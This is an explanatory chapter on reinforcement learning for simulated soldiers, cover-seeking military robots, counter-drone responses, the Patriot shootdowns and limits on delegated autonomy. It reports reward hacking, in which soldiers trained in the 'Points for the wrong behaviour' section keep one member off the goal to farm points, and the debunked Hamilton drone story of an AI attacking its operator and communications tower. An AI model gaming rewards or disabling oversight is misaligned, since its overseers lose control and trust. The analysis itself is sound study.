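A soldier that chooses tiny movements at random mostly stays near its starting point and may take a long time to find a good hiding place. In a follow-up study, *Learning to Take Cover with Navigation-Based Waypoints via Reinforcement Learning* (Aris, Ustun and Kumar, 2023), the soldier instead chooses among points on the map, called waypoints, and the simulator works out the route. The study also raised the number of enemies from one to three. Waypoints could help soldiers succeed more often and cope better with new places. Adding camera images also improved performance but made training take longer.

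Ustun, Hans and colleagues (2025) extended this to teams in *Abstracting Geo-specific Terrains to Scale Up Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 1,812 waypoints across part of Razish, a mock village at the US Army's National Training Center in California. At each step, a soldier could stand still or move to one of up to eight neighbouring waypoints. Four Blue soldiers tried to get at least one team member to a target near the Red team's starting positions, and four Red soldiers tried to stop them. Both sides could shoot, and a soldier hit more than five times was removed from the match.

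The teams learned by self-play, in which each side practises against versions of the opposing side that are also learning. Each pairing then played 100 matches.

| Blue team moved by | Red team moved by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Waypoints | Blue won 70 |
| Small steps | Small steps | Blue won 55 |
| Waypoints | Small steps | Blue won 98 |
| Small steps | Waypoints | Red won 88 |

Blue had an advantage, probably because it could reach a good building for cover sooner. Red's 88 wins with waypoints are the most telling result because Red won despite this disadvantage. However, each row gives the results for only one pair of trained teams, and the 2022 study found that separate training runs can produce widely different results. A hundred matches between the same two teams cannot show how often the method would produce teams that good.

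The paper also describes waypoint movement as similar to that of expert human players. To support this, the researchers traced 51,780 recorded paths from the video game Counter-Strike onto a grid of waypoints. The traced paths differed in length from the players' actual paths by 6.8% on average. This is good evidence that a grid can represent the way people move, but the comparison did not involve the trained soldiers, so it does not show that they move like people.

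A map of waypoints can also go out of date. Darken and Paull, who studied how computer-controlled characters find cover, pointed out that a sparse set of preset hiding places becomes invalid when vehicles move, buildings fall or rubble creates new places to hide. A dense grid that software can regenerate is less vulnerable to these changes, but a robot in a shelled village would still need a recent scan.

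The size of the simulated battlefield also remains an obstacle. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) combines learned and scripted behaviour in a combat simulation. The researchers had successfully trained individual units on boards of up to 5 by 5 squares, but did not expect them to perform well on a larger board.

### Points for the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what the designer wanted. In *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to React to an Ambush for Military Simulations*, Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2024) encountered this problem when they trained three simulated soldiers to reach a goal while staying hidden from a stationary enemy.

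The soldiers earned points for standing on the goal, which was meant to make them wait there for their teammates. The run ended when all three were close to the goal. Two soldiers learned to stand on the goal while the third walked away from it, because this prolonged the run and earned them more points.

An example with invented numbers shows why the team scored more by keeping one soldier away from the goal. Suppose each soldier on the goal earns 1 point per second, a run lasts at most 300 seconds, and the team gets 100 points when everyone has arrived. If all three arrive together after 60 seconds, the team gets 100 points and the run ends. If one stays away, the other two together earn 2 points per second for the remaining 240 seconds, or 480 points. The researchers fixed the problem by making the reward for finishing always larger than what the team could earn by waiting.

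In an earlier version, the researchers deducted points for being visible, and the soldiers tended to stop moving altogether. An untrained soldier that explores will mostly walk into view and lose points, so it soon learns to stand still. Rewarding the soldiers for being hidden helped, but this reward was hard to balance with the reward for progress. Learning became more stable once the enemy could shoot. A dead soldier never collected the reward for reaching the goal, which was enough to teach the soldiers to avoid fire.

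The ambush was much simpler than the title suggests. The soldiers crossed a flat plane with nothing to hide behind, an enemy appeared when they reached the middle, and they had to stop to shoot accurately. They learned to stop, kill the enemy and walk on, although they sometimes looped back towards the start first. Because the ambush came at the same point each time, the soldiers may have learned where to stop rather than how to recognise an attack.

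In another test, a single yes-or-no input set whether the soldiers should charge through enemy fire to a goal or flee and live as long as possible. They learned to do both, usually losing one or two soldiers when they charged. The researchers hoped that a software commander could eventually set such inputs for its subordinates. A policy, rather than a person, would then choose between charging and fleeing, and somebody would have to design its reward function correctly.

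The 2022 study also contained a deliberate loophole. A soldier far enough from its opponent counted as being in cover, on the grounds that the opponent could not practically shoot it from there. Hiding behind something was almost always quicker on those two terrains, so the rule probably made little difference. It would matter more on the supply run, where a robot with the same reward could score full points by driving far enough down an open road, in plain view of an FPV drone.

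People often illustrate the danger with a more dramatic story. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points by destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes told the drone to hold off, so it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

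This never happened, even in a simulation. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied conducting any such simulation. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the logic resembles that of the soldier who walked away. But the story is not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs or whether ordinary testing would catch it. In the documented case, the researchers noticed the odd behaviour and corrected the score.

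### Robots that look for cover

In *CoverNav*, Hossain, Faridee and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated Husky, the type of wheeled robot Wigness and colleagues had used, to reach a destination while staying near objects that might hide it. The robot received points for approaching the destination, holding a steady heading, staying level and keeping near cover, and its score also depended on changes in elevation.

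The team ran all the tests in a simulator. With destinations no more than 12 m away, CoverNav succeeded in 70% to 86% of attempts, depending on the terrain. On the three terrains where the team also tested an existing planner called TERP, their success rates were within a percentage point of each other. When the team set destinations 50 m away, the robot became unstable and kept colliding with things.

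The definition of cover was also loose. The robot counted as in cover if its software recognised a tree, bush, rock, building or disabled vehicle within 10 m. The software did not check whether the object stood between the robot and an observer, so a robot parked in front of a bush, facing the enemy, could count as in cover. The reported results show that the robot could reach a nearby destination while following this reward, but they do not include how long an observer could have seen it, so they do not show that it was hard to spot.

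Hossain, Faridee and colleagues (2024) used a real robot, a small wheeled Jackal, in *EnCoMP*. They avoided trial and error in the field by using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings. To make the recordings, a person drove the robot around fields, woods and built-up areas for about six hours. The software then cut them into short trips, treated a later position on each trip as its destination, and calculated the reward each movement would have earned.

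In offline learning, the software may overrate an action that nobody tried, because no recording shows it going wrong. The team therefore used conservative Q-learning. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking a certain action in a certain situation, and the conservative version of the method lowers that estimate for actions missing from the recordings. Ellis and colleagues took a similar precaution with mud.

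The team tested the robot in a built-up area, a forest and a mixture of the two, at least 10 times in each.

| Measure | Built-up | Forest | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, EnCoMP | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Success, CoverNav | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Time exposed, EnCoMP | 10.5% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Time exposed, CoverNav | 22.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Path length, EnCoMP | 11.0 m | 12.0 m | 12.5 m |

In the built-up area, EnCoMP took 32 seconds on average and was exposed for a little over 3 of them, while CoverNav took 40 seconds and was exposed for 9. This is a useful improvement, measured outdoors on a physical robot. But the trips were only about as long as a bus, and with around 10 runs per setting, a single failure can change the success rate by about 10 percentage points. The method also assumes that the surroundings do not change while the robot drives.

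EnCoMP did much worse in a later comparison. Chauhan, Conover and Bera (2025), in *HAVEN*, tested several methods in a simulated square 20 m across, with randomly placed obstacles and moving enemies. EnCoMP reached the destination in only 42% of runs. Because the enemies moved and a rival team ran the test, this does not refute the earlier result of 95%, but it suggests that result depended heavily on the conditions.

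HAVEN itself succeeded in 97% of runs according to the table of results, or 99% according to the text. It learns only where to head next, and a hand-written controller does the steering. A neural network chooses each point from a short list that leaves out any an enemy can currently see. The network also takes in its three most recent observations. Without that memory, the collision rate rose from 4% to 20% and the average exposure from 2.38 to 4.20 time steps, presumably because an enemy who has gone out of sight is still nearby.

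The figures warrant some caution. An older planner in the same table has a success rate of 97% and a collision rate of 52%, so some runs must have counted as both successes and collisions. The enemies moved at a constant speed, making small random turns, and did not hunt the robot. Chauhan and colleagues left tests on real robots for later.

### From the simulator to a defended street

A policy that works in a simulator can fail outdoors because the real robot moves differently, senses less or meets a different kind of enemy. Movement is probably the easiest of these to simulate accurately. *APREBot* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned to dodge in 4,096 parallel simulations. The simulator represented legs, weight and momentum well enough that the researchers could put the policy straight onto a real robot, which backed away slowly from an approaching person and sprang aside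 from a fast-moving stick and a basketball.

Locating an enemy is harder for a real robot than in these simulations. In the 2022 study, the soldier received the opponent's position at every step, even when none of its rays touched the opponent. HAVEN's three-dimensional test also took the enemies' positions from the simulator. A supply robot under attack may have to judge the attacker's direction from only a noise or an explosion, and if it judges wrongly, it may hide on the exposed side of a wall.

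EnCoMP has a more realistic way of handling this. It divides the surroundings into cells and keeps a probability that each contains a threat, which it updates with Bayes' rule:

new probability = old probability × likelihood of the observation / total over all cells

Suppose an enemy is equally likely to be at any of three windows, and the robot detects a flash that is four times as likely if the enemy is at the first window as if the enemy is at either of the others. The probability for the first window rises from 33% to 67%, and for each of the others it falls to 17%. The robot can then favour ground hidden from the first window while still accounting for the other two. The accuracy of the update depends on the estimate of what a flash means, and sunlight on broken glass could send the robot the wrong way.

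Like the robot that Wigness and colleagues trained, these systems do not distinguish cover from concealment. The rays in the 2022 study registered only "terrain", EnCoMP recognises cover by the height, volume and density of the laser points an object returns, and CoverNav lists bushes alongside buildings. A designer could label materials by what they stop, but the labels would depend on the weapon, since a wall that stops a rifle bullet may not stop a shell.

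A real enemy can also learn. An opponent who has watched ten robots run for the nearest wall will expect the eleventh to do the same, but the opponents in most of these studies stand still or wander and do not adapt. Self-play partly solves this problem, because each side trains against an opponent that improves. However, both sides can learn only what the simulator allows. In the Razish matches, neither team could fly a drone over the roof, so neither had a reason to learn to take cover from above.

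More recent work still relies on simulated opponents. *AGAMOTTO* (November 2026) trains a squad in the RIDE simulator on a model of the National Training Center. The simulator runs faster than real time so that an officer might one day use it to compare plans before an operation. The squad loses 5 points if the enemy kills it, which could make it cautious or reckless, depending on how many points it can earn by taking that risk.

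## Automatic responses to an attack

The simulated soldiers that learned to take cover had up to 5,000 steps to find a hiding place, and their opponent stood still. A supply robot attacked by an FPV drone has a few seconds to respond. An operator may be able to react in that time if the robot stays connected.

### From detection to the all-clear

A robot responds automatically to a drone in five steps: it detects something in the air, classifies it, chooses a response, acts, and later decides that the danger is over. In *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*, de Boisboissel treats a shorter cycle of detection, decision and action as the defining feature of robot autonomy. He estimates that a machine processes information in milliseconds and a person in seconds.

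A fast response is of little use if the robot fails to detect an attacking drone or misidentifies what it detects. A sensor that detects radio signals will miss a drone whose pilot steers it through an optical fibre. A camera can see that drone, but at first it may show only a few dark pixels, which could also be a bird, a friendly drone escorting the robot or an enemy drone on its way elsewhere.

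De Boisboissel gives an example that avoids this difficulty. A robot is following a soldier who suddenly drops into a ditch. The robot should stop, then back up by itself to an earlier position, in case someone is shooting. The robot needs to recognise only the soldier's movement, because the soldier has already detected and classified the danger. A supply robot travelling alone could not rely on a soldier's reaction in this way.

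The simulated soldiers never had to take the last step, deciding when to come out of hiding. On a real road, an empty sky is weak evidence that the route is safe, because some drones land beside it and wait for a vehicle. Bohdan Drozhak, co-founder of the Ukrainian robot maker Rovertech, says in 24 Канал's *В этом самая большая опасность* that once the Russians spot one of the company's robots, they send four to eight FPV drones after it. If one of them disables the robot, he says, more follow until it burns out completely. A robot that drives on after a minute of quiet may meet the next drone, but if it waits half an hour, a wounded soldier may die.

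### Three seconds

In 24 Канал's *Почти все автоматизировано*, Drozhak says that a drone can fly about 20 m in one second. This fits the top speeds of 80 to 90 km/h (22 to 25 m a second) that Ratel Robotics, another Ukrainian manufacturer, gives for its own FPV drones in LB.ua's *Ratel Robotics представила шість нових БпЛА для ударних і розвідувальних завдань* (2026).

If a drone covers 20 m a second and someone first sees it at 60 m, it arrives in three seconds:

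time available = distance at first sight / speed = 60 / 20 = 3 s

An operator has less time than that. The Czech portal Centrum.cz reports that operators see a narrow, delayed view and have to watch the route while keeping the connection alive. The delays in the table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| Step | Operator | Software on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The image reaches whoever decides | 0.3 s | 0 s |
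| Noticing, recognising and deciding | 1.2 s | 0.2 s |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.1 s | 0 s |
| The robot begins to change direction | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Time left before impact | 1.0 s | 2.4 s |

A slow robot cannot move far in one second. Ratel Robotics' Ratel H, which weighs 1.1 tonnes, moves at 8 km/h, according to UNIAN's *Украинский наземный робот может запускать FPV-дроны у линии фронта*. It would travel 2.2 m in the operator's remaining second and 5.3 m in the software's 2.4 seconds. A robot with a top speed of 15 km/h would travel 4.2 m and 10 m. If the drone came at 25 m a second, the operator would have 0.4 seconds left. If the operator first saw it at 40 m, they would have no time left, even at the drone's slower speed.

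Software may be worse at dodging than this suggests, because the drone's pilot is also watching and can turn too if the robot turns early. Centrum.cz reports that Ukrainian operators train in virtual reality to time the robot's move so that the pilot can't correct the drone's course in time. A program that swerves the instant it detects a drone would give the pilot time to correct. Software would be more useful for timing the turn precisely and for dodging when the link to the operator has failed.

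Detecting the drone earlier helps more than reacting faster. If a sensor 500 m up the road reports the same drone, the robot gains 25 seconds. Indian Defense News' *FireAnt Robot Lays Ground Sensor Network To Spot Incoming Enemy Drones* (2026) describes a US Army trial of a similar approach in Morocco in October 2026. A small ground robot called FireAnt carried six sensors on rails along its sides and released them onto the ground, where they formed a network to detect drones by sound or sight. The Army has not disclosed how the sensors work, their range or how well they performed.

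Larger vehicles can carry their own long-range sensors. Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) describes Thales' RapidStriker, which combines radar, cameras and guided rockets and takes up to 40 seconds to engage a target after detecting it. A drone flying at 20 m a second covers 800 m in 40 seconds, which is tolerable for a system with a range of 1 to 5 km. But RapidStriker needs a vehicle of 10 to 15 tonnes, roughly ten times the weight of the Ratel H.

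### What each response can harm

A response that saves the robot may hurt someone else, and the possible harm differs greatly from one response to the next.

| Response | How it might help | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Makes the robot less noticeable, or steadies it for a shot | The robot and anyone aboard, if the drone has already found them |
| Swerve | The drone misses | A wounded passenger, and people beside the track |
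| Hide | The pilot loses sight of the robot, or something solid absorbs the blast | Anyone already sheltering there |
| Release smoke | The pilot cannot aim | The view of the robot's own cameras and of soldiers nearby |
| Fire a net | The drone crashes before it arrives | Friendly drones, and people underneath when the drone comes down |
| Fire a gun | The drone breaks up farther away | Anyone in the line of fire, including well beyond the drone |

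Of the automatic responses, stopping is the least dangerous to other people, but it is often the least useful. It works best for a robot that is already hard to see. UNIAN's *Росіяни показали дрон-"кущ", і це може бути досить ефективно* describes a Russian Kuryer robot covered in so many small branches that it looks like a bush from a short distance. Analysts at Defense Express point out that a bush moving across a field is suspicious, but the operator can park the robot and wait for a drone to leave. The branches would get in the way of a weapon, and the metal cage under them reduces the load the robot can carry.

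A drone stopped by a net still carries its explosive, so Rovertech's simulations include where the drone will fall and whether it will still have enough momentum to reach the robot. They also account for wind and the robot's own movement. These calculations concern the danger to the robot. If soldiers are walking beside it, someone would have to add them to the simulation, and the robot would have to locate them.

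A gun can do harm much farther away, because a bullet that misses a low-flying drone keeps travelling until it lands. A designer can limit the directions in which the gun may fire, but drones can then approach safely from the blocked directions.

### What robots at the front did by late 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Combat Hawks, a Ukrainian uncrewed systems battalion, released a video of a drone flying at a ground robot from the side. The robot keeps going until a hit seems unavoidable, then slides sideways on the dirt road, and the drone flies past. Censor.NET's *UGV operator from 25th Brigade evades Russian FPV drone attack* attributes the manoeuvre to the operator.

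A second video shows a Termit robot of the 66th Brigade turning away from a Russian FPV drone at the last moment. The robot then delivered its supplies, according to *UGV operator of "Asgard" crew dodged Russian FPV drone*. The drone came from behind. Kikar HaShabbat's *קרב רובוטים אכזרי* reports a suggestion from the online discussion that the robot had a rear-facing camera and that a second person, perhaps a drone pilot, was helping the operator spot the threat.

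The videos prove that an operator can dodge an FPV drone. They do not show how often this works, since brigades have little reason to publish failed attempts. Centrum.cz concluded in October that no system that dodges FPV drones without human help was publicly known to be in combat use. The four-legged research robot that sprang away from a basketball shows that the movement is feasible, but an FPV drone, unlike a basketball, can correct its course.

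Net launchers are further along in development. LB.ua's *Ratel Robotics розпочали серійне виробництво системи захисту НРК від FPV-дронів* (November 2026) reported that Ratel Robotics had begun series production of a launcher for its ground robots while trials were still going on. Stereo cameras scan the sky, and a neural network detects and tracks drones. When a drone comes close enough, the system times the shot and fires without an operator aiming. An earlier version with three barrels proved inadequate in use, so the new one has eight, pointing in different directions. The company has given no interception rate.

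Delo's *Ni je boljše spodbude za vojaške inovacije, kot je vojna* describes a Ratel H that brakes when it senses danger overhead and then brings the drone down with a net. If the software also applies the brakes, both the stop and the shot are automatic, though stopping is much simpler than dodging. Although the launcher fires only a net, it comes close to being an autonomous weapon under the US definition, which depends on who selects and engages the target.

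Rovertech's competing system, the Tarantul, also detects drones with AI and launches nets. Drozhak says it could intercept up to 19 drones under the most favourable conditions. This is the manufacturer's figure, and it does not show how many drones the system would intercept in ordinary conditions.

The company SMART BIRDS leaves the decision to fire to a person. Its Voron robot can carry eight launchers with two nets each, and the operator has to spot the drone on camera and press the button, according to 24 Канал's *Украинского наземного робота научили отбиваться от FPV-дронов с помощью сеток*. The makers state a range of up to 45 m. With the delays assumed above, the command to fire arrives 1.6 seconds after the drone comes into view at 60 m, when it is still 28 m away, so on paper a person is fast enough. However, the operator has to be looking in the right direction when the drone appears,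 a problem that an automatic system with cameras on all sides avoids.

Published accounts of robots firing guns often leave out the most important detail, which is whether a person gave the order to fire. UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone* reports that a Droid TW-7.62 used automatic tracking to hit a drone with its machine gun. Tracking keeps the gun on the target, but a person may still have given the order to fire. By contrast, *Ukrainian ground drone guns down Russian FPV "sleeper drone" lying in wait* describes an operator who spotted a drone sitting on a road and shot it by remote control, with no three-second limit.

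A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Afghan, whose brigade uses armed ground robots, explains the usual practice for armed robots in general in tportal's *Naoružani su, napadaju iz zasjede*, which draws on BBC reporting. The robots can move, observe and detect the enemy by themselves, but an operator decides whether to open fire, because a robot might misidentify its target or attack a civilian. Firing at a drone in the air poses less of that risk, which is probably why firing at drones is being automated first.

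In February 2026 Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, told Janes that his unit was looking for a mobile, autonomous defence against FPV drones. Later in the year he told Business Insider that ground robots had stopped individual drones, but that it would be wrong to promise a transformed battlefield within 12 months. Fakti.bg's summary of that report adds that most of the systems are still being tested or in limited use, and that they mainly protect the robot itself, not the infantry around it.

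Both sides are also trying to stop drones farther away. Russia's Gumich RTK exhibited a ground robot with eight interceptor projectiles in October 2025, mainly for use against reconnaissance drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *C-UAS robotic ground vehicles* (2025). РБК-Україна's *В Україні створили НРК з дронами-перехоплювачами на борту* reports that Ukraine's Ratel Robotics plans to launch interceptor drones from its robots and is developing the boxes to carry them.

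### False alarms and missed attacks

A detector usually produces a score for how much an object resembles an attacking drone, and the designer sets the threshold at which the robot responds. The robot can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it responds to something harmless, and a missed attack, when it fails to respond to a real one.

Suppose that a robot's cameras detect 1,000 flying objects in a month, of which 20 are attacking drones and 980 are birds, friendly drones and drones passing by. These figures are invented, but most of the flying objects a robot detects are generally not attacking drones.

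| Threshold | Attacks answered | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of responses that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Medium | 17 | 3 | 20 | 46% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 2 | 86% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. Even at the medium setting, where it wrongly reacts to only 2% of harmless objects, most responses are mistakes because harmless objects are so much more common than attacks.

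Which threshold is best depends on what each error costs. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* is the cost of a missed attack, and the response always works, the robot should respond when the probability *p* of an attack satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If losing the robot counts as 100 points of harm and a needless stop counts as 1, the robot should brake whenever an attack is more than about 1% likely. If a wasted net counts as 5, the threshold for firing it is about 5%. If a needless burst of gunfire towards a village counts as 900, the threshold for shooting is 90%. One robot therefore needs a different threshold for each response, and it can reasonably brake for a shadow that it should not shoot at.

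As with a reward function, changing one number can reverse what the robot does. If the robot is carrying a wounded soldier and the designer raises the penalty for a missed attack to 1,000, the threshold for firing the gun falls to 47%. The robot could then fire towards the village even when the object was more likely than not to be harmless.

Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, but better information can. Drozhak says that the Tarantul uses several AI models together, with data from various sensors, to avoid both false alarms and failures to fire. Imagine three detectors that each make either error 10% of the time, with the robot following the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

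3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

However, if low sun blinds the camera that all three models depend on, they will be wrong together and the vote will not help. Using different kinds of sensor therefore helps more than adding models.

### Provoking a response

An enemy who knows what triggers a response can deliberately cause the same false alarms that birds cause by accident. Drozhak expects Russian pilots to fly up to a robot, make it fire and leave before the net arrives. A launcher with eight nets can run out quickly this way, particularly if four to eight drones attack each robot.

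Rovertech's answer is to hold fire until the drone is too close to get away. This makes a feint riskier for the pilot, but it uses up part of the three seconds, and if the first net misses there may be no time to fire another. Drozhak assumes the Russians will adapt again and says developers have to prepare second and third countermeasures in advance.

An enemy can exploit a robot's automatic movements just as easily. If a robot always stops when it detects a drone, the enemy can hold up a supply run with an unarmed one. De Boisboissel argues that soldiers can rely on robots only if the enemy cannot deceive the robots' sensors and weapons. That standard is hard to meet with a camera that has to tell one small drone from another.

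A designer could make the robot's reactions less regular. But the soldiers walking next to it would then also find them harder to predict, and the robot might swerve into them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that respond automatically to incoming missiles, such as the naval guns described earlier. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) covers air-defence systems and active protection systems, which defend a single vehicle against incoming projectiles. The most useful example of what can go wrong is the American Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

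In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot missile system as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

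Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found a long chain of causes. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

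People made the decision to fire, and they had about a minute to make it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this accident, commanders tried to restore a human check. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed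 it. The safeguard failed because the officer had forgotten, or had never known, what the order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused casualties or damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board reckoned that the 60 Patriot units on the ground could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

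Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, so 18% of the decisions to fire were mistakes, even though the error rate per object was close to zero. The invented robot with its 980 harmless objects has the same problem. A maker can truthfully advertise a tiny error rate per object even when a large share of the shots are fired at the wrong target.

After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. This in effect raised the threshold for firing almost to its maximum. It prevented further false alarms, but approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the absence of further missiles to luck.

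The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews should not trust the system blindly, but doubts that people can supervise it well, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He still considers a high level of automation necessary when too many missiles arrive at once for the crew to handle.

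Eight drones converging on one robot could overwhelm an operator in the same way, but the panic would last three seconds instead of a minute. A veto would not help much. With the assumed delays, stopping a shot takes 1.6 seconds, as long as ordering one, so an operator with enough time to veto the net could also have fired it. For the shortest attacks, people have to exercise control in advance by deciding where the launcher may be switched on, in which directions it may fire, and whether it holds nets or bullets. They also have to know what each switch does, which the officer who ordered the launchers to ready apparently did not.

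## Delegating a series of actions over an area and a period

Limits on where a net launcher may fire apply to a single response that lasts a few seconds. A supply run of 10 km each way lasts hours and involves many movements, waits and reactions. If the link fails early on, the commander has in effect approved all of them before departure, including combinations nobody considered.

### How software picks the next behaviour

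To join behaviours into a mission, engineers describe each one in three parts: when it may start, what it does, and when it ends. Hiding, for example, may start when the robot detects a drone. The robot then drives to a sheltered spot and waits, and the behaviour ends once it has detected no drone for 15 minutes. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a package an option and write it as

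*o* = (*I*, π, β)

Here *I* is the set of situations in which the behaviour may start, π is the policy the software follows while the behaviour runs, and β is the probability, in each situation, that the behaviour ends there. Even with an excellent policy for hiding, a robot is useless if the end condition is never met, because it will stay hidden.

The robot then needs a way to pick its next behaviour. In a state machine, engineers list the behaviours and write down which event switches the robot from one to another. This is easy to follow for four or five behaviours, but ten allow up to 90 switches, and a forgotten one can leave the robot stuck.

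A behaviour tree replaces most of those switches with an order of priority. In a simple version, the software goes down a list of behaviours many times a second and runs the first one whose conditions hold. To add a behaviour, the engineer only has to find its place in the order.

A learned high-level policy can also make the choice. HAVEN, which learned only where to head next, worked partly in this way. Such a policy can take into account factors that a fixed order leaves out, but its priorities aren't written down for a commander to read.

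### Hiding or hurrying

On the way back from the position, the supply robot might use this behaviour tree:

| Priority | May start when | What the robot does | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It detects a drone | Drives to the nearest shelter and waits | It has detected no drone for 15 minutes |
| 2 | Something blocks the track | Looks for a way round | It is back on the track |
| 3 | A wounded soldier is aboard | Drives towards the surgeon | It arrives |
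| 4 | Nothing above applies | Stands still and listens for orders | An order arrives |

The medic at the position thinks the soldier must reach a surgeon within two hours. At 10 km/h the drive takes one hour, which leaves one hour for stops. Four stops of 15 minutes use up that hour, and a fifth makes the robot late. If a drone passes every 12 minutes, the timer keeps restarting before it runs out, and the robot never leaves its shelter.

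Hiding is a defensible choice at each moment, and an operator who saw only that moment might well approve it, but the soldier could still die in the ditch if the robot keeps hiding. Moving the drive to the surgeon to the top of the robot's priority list doesn't help, because the robot would then never hide.

A better rule makes hiding depend on the time to spare:

time to spare = time left − distance left / speed

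After 50 minutes, with 5 km to go, the robot has 70 minutes left and needs 30 of them for driving, so it can hide for up to 40. Once it has no spare time left, it keeps driving. This prevents the endless wait, but it can also send the robot onto the road with a drone directly overhead, when waiting another five minutes might have done the soldier little harm. The two hours were only the medic's estimate, and the danger to the soldier does not suddenly increase at minute 120.

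A learned high-level policy could weigh the two risks continuously. But its designer would first have to set a numerical weight for a minute of bleeding relative to the chance of a hit, as in the choice between the road and the tree line. Every method of joining behaviours contains that judgement, but some make it easier for a commander to find and object to.

### Acceptable steps and an unacceptable mission

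The chance that a whole mission works can be much lower than the chance that any one step does. The simulated soldiers that Aris and colleagues trained on a campus found cover in 83% of attempts in unfamiliar areas. If a robot with the same success rate has to hide three times, and the attempts are independent, all three succeed only 57% of the time:

0.83³ = 0.57

| Success per attempt | All of 3 succeed | All of 10 succeed |
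|---|---|---|
| 83% | 57% | 16% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

A commander who will accept a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts needs a robot with about a 99% chance of success on each attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Fog that blocks the camera's view may spoil all three attempts on one trip and none on the next. If every trip has either three failures or none, 83% of trips go well, but if no trip has more than one failure, 49% do. The figure of 57% lies between these extremes and is only an illustration.

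A failed attempt also need not end the mission. If the robot can retry once at each stop, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, it finds cover 97% of the time at each stop and succeeds at all three 92% of the time. To retry, it has to survive the failure and detect it. Detecting it may be harder, because if the robot wrongly classifies its position as hidden from a drone, nothing prompts it to move.

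Early choices also restrict later ones. For example, a robot reaches a fork where it can follow either bank of a river, and the software takes the north bank because it has more trees, as any operator would have done. Four kilometres on, the bridge is down. After two earlier detours, the robot doesn't have enough battery to go back and around, so the software picks the least bad option left, a ford in full view of the enemy. The operator would probably approve the ford too, given the alternatives, but might well have chosen the south bank if they had known at the fork that the north bank could lead to that ford.

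Meanwhile, the facts behind the order get older. If a robot moves at speed *v* and has been out of contact for time *t*, it could be anywhere within a circle of area

*A* = π(*vt*)²

A robot moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 km² after 30 minutes and 314 km² after an hour. Doubling the time quadruples the area. These figures are upper limits that assume open ground, and rivers, minefields and the available tracks reduce the area a robot can reach. A commander who sets no limits would still need to know about everything in the circle, including what will be there when the robot arrives.

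A drone photograph taken at five in the morning may show an empty village. By seven, three families may have returned for their belongings and be sheltering from shellfire behind a wall that the robot's map marks as cover. The commander's approval for the robot to stop behind that wall did not extend to stopping beside the families.

### Limits on space and time

De Boisboissel proposes that designers limit any autonomy to a defined space and period. He also wants military leaders to plan the mission with the machine in mind from start to finish, and to specify when it may act on its own and which constraints it must respect.

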